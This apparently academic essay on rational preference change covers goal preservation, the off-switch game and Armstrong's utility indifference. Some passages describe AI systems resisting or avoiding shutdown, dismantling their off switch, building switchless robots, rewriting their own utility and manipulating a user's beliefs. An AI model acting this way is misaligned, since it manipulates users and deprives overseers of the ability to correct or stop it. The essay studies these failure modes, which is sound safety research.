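Philosophers call a preference adaptive if someone forms it by adjusting to limited options, like the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Giving a person's past, present and future selves equal weight can make such adjustment look like a good plan. Suppose a woman living under an oppressive law can either campaign against it, with modest success, or learn to approve of it. All her selves would rate the result of the campaign at 4. If she gives in, her past and present selves rate the result at 2, but her future self, who has come to like the law, rates it at 11. Giving in scores (2 + 2 + 11) / 3 = 5, while campaigning scores 4.

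Pettigrew finds this conclusion intolerable. One remedy is to give no weight to a self whose values are morally impermissible, such as one who has come to value oppression. For milder cases, he suggests giving a self less weight the more its relevant values differ from one's present ones. If the resigned self gets a weight of only 0.2, giving in scores 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 11 = 3.8, so the woman should campaign.

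But closeness to one's present values is a poor test when those values are the result of pressure. Suppose a woman grew up being told that women shouldn't study, and has come to agree. She rates staying at home at 4 and going to university at 2, though after a year there she would rate it at 11. The same calculation as before now favours staying at home. The weights depend on how far each woman would change, not on what shaped her present values, so they can't distinguish the two women.

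One could ask whether the person approves of what caused the preference. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein propose a test like this for nudges, which are ways of presenting a choice that steer people without removing any options. A nudge passes if the people it steers are themselves happy with the result. Paul and Sunstein noticed that a nudge can pass by giving people the values that lead them to approve of it. In Pettigrew's version, a government uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to get him to adopt a child. He is glad when he finds out, because by then he loves the child more than anything. Pettigrew has since proposed using his weighted utilities to build a better test. This would at least give some weight to the preferences of his earlier self, who didn't want to adopt. But if his later love were strong enough, it could outweigh those preferences, however sinister the methods.

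Once he is a parent, his love for the child ought to count heavily in what he does next, for the child's sake as well as his own. But the government can't use that love to justify what it did. A preference produced by pressure can deserve weight once someone has it, even if this gives no one a reason to produce it.

### An assistant that can change the person it serves

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study an AI assistant that acts for a person whose preferences it can change. In their model, each of the person's possible states of mind has its own reward function for scoring the assistant's actions, and those actions can change both the world and the person's state of mind. In their example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob scores the first showing at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist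 who scores each later one at 100. If the assistant maximises the total of Bob's scores as he gives them, it should convert him whenever it has three or more steps. If it always uses his initial scores, it leaves him alone, but it would also keep someone who was already a conspiracy theorist from changing his mind. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives for the assistant and find that each one either permits influence that people may not want or makes the assistant too cautious. The most cautious objective allows a course of action only if it scores at least as highly as doing nothing under the reward function of every state of mind the person could reach. For Bob, that rules out everything except doing nothing. They also point out that the same numbers can describe influence that most people would welcome, so the model alone can't determine which of Bob's preferences the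 assistant should serve.

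## Whether an agent should accept, resist or choose a change in its own preferences

Bob had no say in whether the assistant changed him, but suppose that Nora can choose whether to be changed. She is content with her quiet evenings, and a hypnotist offers to replace her liking for them with a lasting love of travel. She will spend the next few years travelling if she accepts and at home if she refuses.

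| | Utility by her present preferences | Utility by the preferences she would then have |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse and stay at home | 6 | 6 |
| Accept and travel | 1 | 10 |

Nora has to decide with her current preferences, so it seems she should refuse, because 6 is more than 1. The 10 measures how much a lover of travel would enjoy that life, and Nora has no present wish to please such a person. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that intelligent machines would protect their goals for the same reason, since a goal is more likely to be achieved if the machine keeps working towards it.

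### The argument for keeping one's preferences

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues turned Omohundro's argument into a theorem. At each step, their agent chooses an action and can also choose its utility function for the next step. They proved that the agent will make no change that matters if it foresees how a new utility function would alter its later actions and judges the results by its current utility function. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already reached a similar conclusion.

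One example is a program that plays chess by typing its moves and gets a reward of up to 1 for legal moves and wins. A bug lets it type a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens. If the program scores the future by whichever utility function it will have at the time, it will type the command, since nothing could score higher. If it scores the future by its present function, it won't type the command, provided it predicts that doing so would make it stop trying to win. Without that prediction, it expects to lose nothing by typing the command.

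Rhyss, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, accept that keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it, but deny that dropping one is irrational. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day, and she doesn't press it. She paints on the first day but not on the second, when she no longer wants the wall to be blue. So she never fails to achieve a goal she still has.

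In a discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a critic replied that Marian is wrong to decide not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall at that moment and is giving up something she needs to get one. The critic seems right if Marian wants the wall to be blue whatever she may want later. If she only wants to act on whatever goal she has at the time, she has no reason to press the button. The argument for keeping one's preferences therefore applies only to an agent that cares now about what happens after its preferences change, and rationality alone may not guarantee that it does.

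### Changes an agent should welcome

Even an agent that cares about the future needn't resist every change. Everitt and colleagues point out that a program could safely rewrite itself to run faster if it kept acting the same way.

Changing her preferences may also be the better choice by Nora's present utilities. Suppose she would like to be more adventurous, and becoming so is worth 6 points to her now. Accepting the hypnotist's offer is then worth 1 + 6 = 7, compared with 6 for refusing. Everitt and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that an agent's utility doesn't depend on which changes it has made to itself.

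Obedience can have the same effect. If Martha, who wants above all to obey God, came to believe that God wanted her to love travel, she would go to the hypnotist. Nora might go because her director ordered her to, if she cared enough about obeying him, whether or not he had the kind of authority Raz describes. But both women would have reason to refuse a treatment that removed their desire to obey.

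An agent that is unsure what to value has another reason to accept correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that wants whatever a particular person wants, but isn't sure what that is. The robot can carry out a plan immediately, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the person switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot thinks the plan is worth 10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected utility of 6 − 4 = 2, and switching itself off has an expected utility of 0. If she knows what she wants, she will stop the plan only if it is bad, so proposing it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot never loses by letting a rational human decide, and that it expects to gain whenever it is unsure whether the plan is good or bad.

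If the human makes mistakes, the robot may do better to ignore her. Let q be the probability that she judges the plan correctly. Proposing the plan is worth 6q − 4(1 − q) = 10q − 4, which is more than 2 only if q is above 0.6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

The argument for keeping one's preferences applies to this robot too. When the human stops it, it learns that the plan was bad, and only a derived preference changes. Its fundamental preference is to give her what she wants, and it would have good reason to resist losing that preference.

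Uncertainty does not always make an agent willing to learn. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes an agent that thinks it equally likely that only cakes have value and that only deaths do. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask beforehand which moral view is right.

If the agent doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, which it values at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, it is equally likely to bake one cake, which it now values at 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, or to cause three deaths. The average is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1, so it doesn't ask. It mistakenly judges what it will do after the answer by the values it had before. Asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2 by the values it would have when it acts.

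That correction creates a different problem if the agent can predict the answer. If it knows that it would hear "cake", asking is worth 1 and staying ignorant is still worth 1.5, so it prefers not to ask. Armstrong proposes requiring that the agent never be able to predict which way an action will shift its values, whatever else it knows. If it is sure that it would hear "cake", it should already value only cakes, so it gains nothing by not asking. But Armstrong doesn't know how to design an agent that meets this requirement.

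### Adopting preferences for their effects

The hypnotist's treatment would affect only what Nora does. But people's preferences also affect how others treat them, and the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh argues that a rational agent should sometimes change its preferences for that reason.

The main example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two prisoners, whom we can call Ada and Ben, each decide once whether to confess, without knowing what the other has decided. Staying silent counts as cooperating and confessing as defecting. Both want only to spend as little time in jail as possible. Ada's utilities are as follows, and Ben's are the same with the roles reversed:

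| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ada cooperates | 3 | 1 |
| Ada defects | 4 | 2 |

Defecting gives Ada and Ben each more whatever the other does, as it did for Nora when she thought only of her own gain from a shared task. Both therefore defect and get 2, although they would both have got 3 by cooperating. MacIntosh adds an earlier stage in which Ada and Ben can see each other's preferences and change their own.

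Gauthier suggested that Ada should acquire a disposition to cooperate with people who have the same disposition. MacIntosh (1991), in *Preference's Progress*, objects that once Ben has acted, the disposition can no longer influence him. Ada still wants as little time in jail as possible, so she would then do best to drop the disposition and defect, and Ben can foresee this. If she couldn't drop it, the disposition would force her to cooperate without giving her a reason to.

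MacIntosh's solution is for Ada to change her preferences. Moving mutual cooperation to the top of her ranking without changing the rest isn't enough. Suppose she then values mutual cooperation at 40, defecting while Ben cooperates at 30, mutual defection at 20, and cooperating while he defects at 10. If she thinks he is equally likely to cooperate or defect, cooperating is worth 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 10 = 25 and defecting is worth 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 20 = 25, so she still has no reason to cooperate rather than defect. If she came to prefer cooperating whatever he did, he could keep his old preferences and exploit her.

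In *Co-operative Solutions to the Prisoner's Dilemma* (MacIntosh 1991), the recommended preferences are, from strongest to weakest:

1. to defect against anyone who will probably defect, and against anyone who cooperates with everybody or with nobody
2. that both cooperate
3. to cooperate with people whose first two preferences are the same as these, unless they will probably defect
4. to defect while such a person cooperates
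5. to cooperate while the other person defects

If Ben has these preferences too, and Ada doesn't expect him to defect, the first preference doesn't apply. She can satisfy the third by cooperating, but at best the fourth by defecting, so she cooperates. He reasons in the same way. By her original utilities, her results against different partners are:

| Ada's preferences | Ben keeps his old preferences | Ben adopts MacIntosh's list | Ben cooperates with everybody |
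|---|---|---|---|
| Her old ones | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Cooperate with everybody | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| MacIntosh's list | 2 | **3** | 4 |

The list never does worse than Ada's old preferences, and it does better against someone who has also adopted it, so she has reason to adopt it without waiting for Ben.

This depends on Ben reading Ada's preferences correctly. Suppose he has adopted the list, she can see that he has, and he misreads her preferences one time in ten, whether she has kept the old ones or adopted the new ones. Adopting the list then gives her 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, and keeping her old preferences gives her 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.2. If he misread her more than a quarter of the time, she would do better to keep her old preferences and hope he mistook them for the new ones.

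### Whether the adopted preferences last

Once Ben has cooperated, Ada could gain a point on her old scale by defecting, but she no longer cares about that scale. She now prefers to cooperate, and she prefers not to return to her old preferences because she would then defect. The argument for keeping one's preferences now supports keeping the new ones. They are more stable than Gauthier's disposition because she has kept no old preference that would give her a reason to drop them.

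Ada and Ben will still both defect if each expects the other to, because the first preference on the list is the strongest and applies when the other person will probably defect. Their expectations will then prove correct. MacIntosh's argument that they will cooperate assumes that they don't start out with these expectations. Seeing each other's preferences doesn't rule out the expectations, because the preferences are consistent with both cooperating and with both defecting.

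The stability of an adopted preference can also be a drawback. *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality* (MacIntosh, 1992) considers a nuclear power whose leader wants as little harm as possible. An enemy will attack unless the leader would really retaliate, but retaliating after an attack would only kill more people. MacIntosh argues that the leader should come to prefer retaliation for its own sake, because that preference makes an attack much less likely.

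The leader should change his preferences only as much as deterrence requires. He should come to want retaliation only against an attacker whom the threat could have deterred, and should go on hating harm in every other situation. But deterrence can fail even against such an enemy. The leader will then kill people for a reason that would once have appalled him, and he won't regret having become someone who wants to. The change may still have been a good gamble by his old preferences. That doesn't make it good that he still wants to retaliate after deterrence has failed, although the enemy would have had nothing to fear if he were going to lose that desire.

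Kavka called such changes a corruption of the agent. MacIntosh replies that the leader violates no standard of rationality, because he does as well as he can by his old preferences when he changes them and by his new ones when he retaliates. This answers the charge of irrationality better than the charge of corruption, since a person can be consistent at every step and still become worse.

It is also unclear how anybody could make the change. MacIntosh thinks that an ideally rational person would acquire the new preference as soon as she saw the advantage of having it, much as she acquires a belief on seeing good evidence. That is hard to accept, because someone offered a million dollars to intend to drink the toxin doesn't start wanting to drink it merely because wanting to would earn the money. MacIntosh allows that real people may need slower conditioning, and that they should then weigh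 its disadvantages. Someone who wants above all to stay true to her present self has no reason to change.

### An agent that is indifferent to the change

The designer of a machine may want it neither to resist a change in its goals nor to try to bring one about. Armstrong describes an agent of this kind. Suppose that a household robot wants to clean, and its owner will later switch it to cooking. Let u be its utility from cleaning and v its utility from cooking. The signal to switch passes through a random device that almost always lets it through, but has a tiny chance of blocking it for good. Write u→v for the event that the signal gets through and u→u for the event that it doesn't. When the switch happens, the robot's utility changes from u to

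v − E(v | u→v) + E(u | u→u)

Here E(v | u→v) is the amount of v that the robot expects if the signal gets through, and E(u | u→u) is the amount of u that it expects if the signal fails. (If the robot has switched before, constants from those switches carry over.) The formula takes away what the robot expects to gain as a cook and gives it what it would have expected as a cleaner. Suppose that it expects 10 from going on cleaning:

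| | Expected utility without compensation | Expected utility with compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Goes on cleaning | 10 | 10 |
| Switches to cooking in a bad kitchen | 4 | 4 − 4 + 10 = 10 |
| Switches to cooking in a good kitchen | 30 | 30 − 30 + 10 = 10 |

Without compensation, a robot that judged each future by the utilities it would have in that future would try to prevent a switch in a bad kitchen and cause one in a good kitchen. With compensation, it gains nothing by preventing or causing the switch. After the switch, the two added terms are fixed numbers, so the robot can raise its utility only by cooking well. In the bad kitchen, a v of 5 would give it 5 − 4 + 10 = 11, and a v of 3 would give it 9.

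Armstrong proved that such an agent acts only to maximise u before the switch and only to maximise v afterwards. Before the switch, it acts as if the signal were going to fail, although it has no false beliefs about the signal. If the robot can earn 5 units of u today or 8 next week, but not both, it will wait for the 8 even if it knows the switch will come tomorrow. It would also wreck the kitchen today if that made the floors slightly cleaner, because it doesn't yet care about cooking.

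The best-known weakness is that an indifferent agent has no motive to keep the switch working. If the robot could use parts of the switch to improve its vacuum cleaner, and so raise its expected u from 10 to 10.1, it would take the switch apart. It wouldn't give up even 0.01 units of u to repair it. It might also build other robots that had no switch. Armstrong accepts that designers would have to combine indifference with more active measures. They could give the robot half a point for a working switch, but it would still take the switch apart if it gained more than half a point by doing so.

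The compensation also has to account for choices the agent makes before it reaches the point where its preferences could change. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a simple version for a shutdown button, in which a system that is shut down receives whatever it would otherwise have expected to earn from the button onward. This removes its reason to resist at the button, but not its reason to take a route that avoids the button. If such a route were worth 10.5 and the route past the button only 10, the system would avoid the button.

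*Human Control* (2023) sets out conditions under which indifference keeps a system open to shutdown. Among other things, the human must stay vigilant and still be able to shut down the system and anything it has built. Even then the guarantee is weak, because it requires the system to be able to obey a later instruction whatever it did earlier. The robot that depends on a human to tell it what is good has an advantage here, because it expects to do better with a working off switch than without one as long as it is unsure of her wishes and trusts her judgement.

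### What each approach counts

| | Counted in the decision | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping one's preferences | How the change would affect the agent's own later actions, judged by its present utilities | How others would respond to its new preferences |
| MacIntosh's revision | Those actions and other people's responses, judged by its present utilities | Whether the new preferences are good in any other way |
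| Armstrong's indifference | Before the switch, u as if the signal will fail; afterwards, v | Whether the switch happens, and whether v is better than u |

Omohundro and MacIntosh both have the agent choose by its present utilities, so they disagree less than they first seem to. Suppose a travel company could tell that Nora had come to love travel, and would reward her with something she now values at 7. Accepting the hypnotist's offer would then be worth 1 + 7 = 8, and she should accept on either view. Neither view gives separate weight to the 10 that her later self would enjoy, whereas Pettigrew's weighted sum would. Neither view considers which self would be in a better position to judge, a question Spohn found missing from global decision models.

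An indifferent agent doesn't have to answer these questions, because its programmers have already decided when it should switch values and what it should value afterwards. Armstrong says the "much bigger" part of the problem is getting an agent to converge on values that are good for people.
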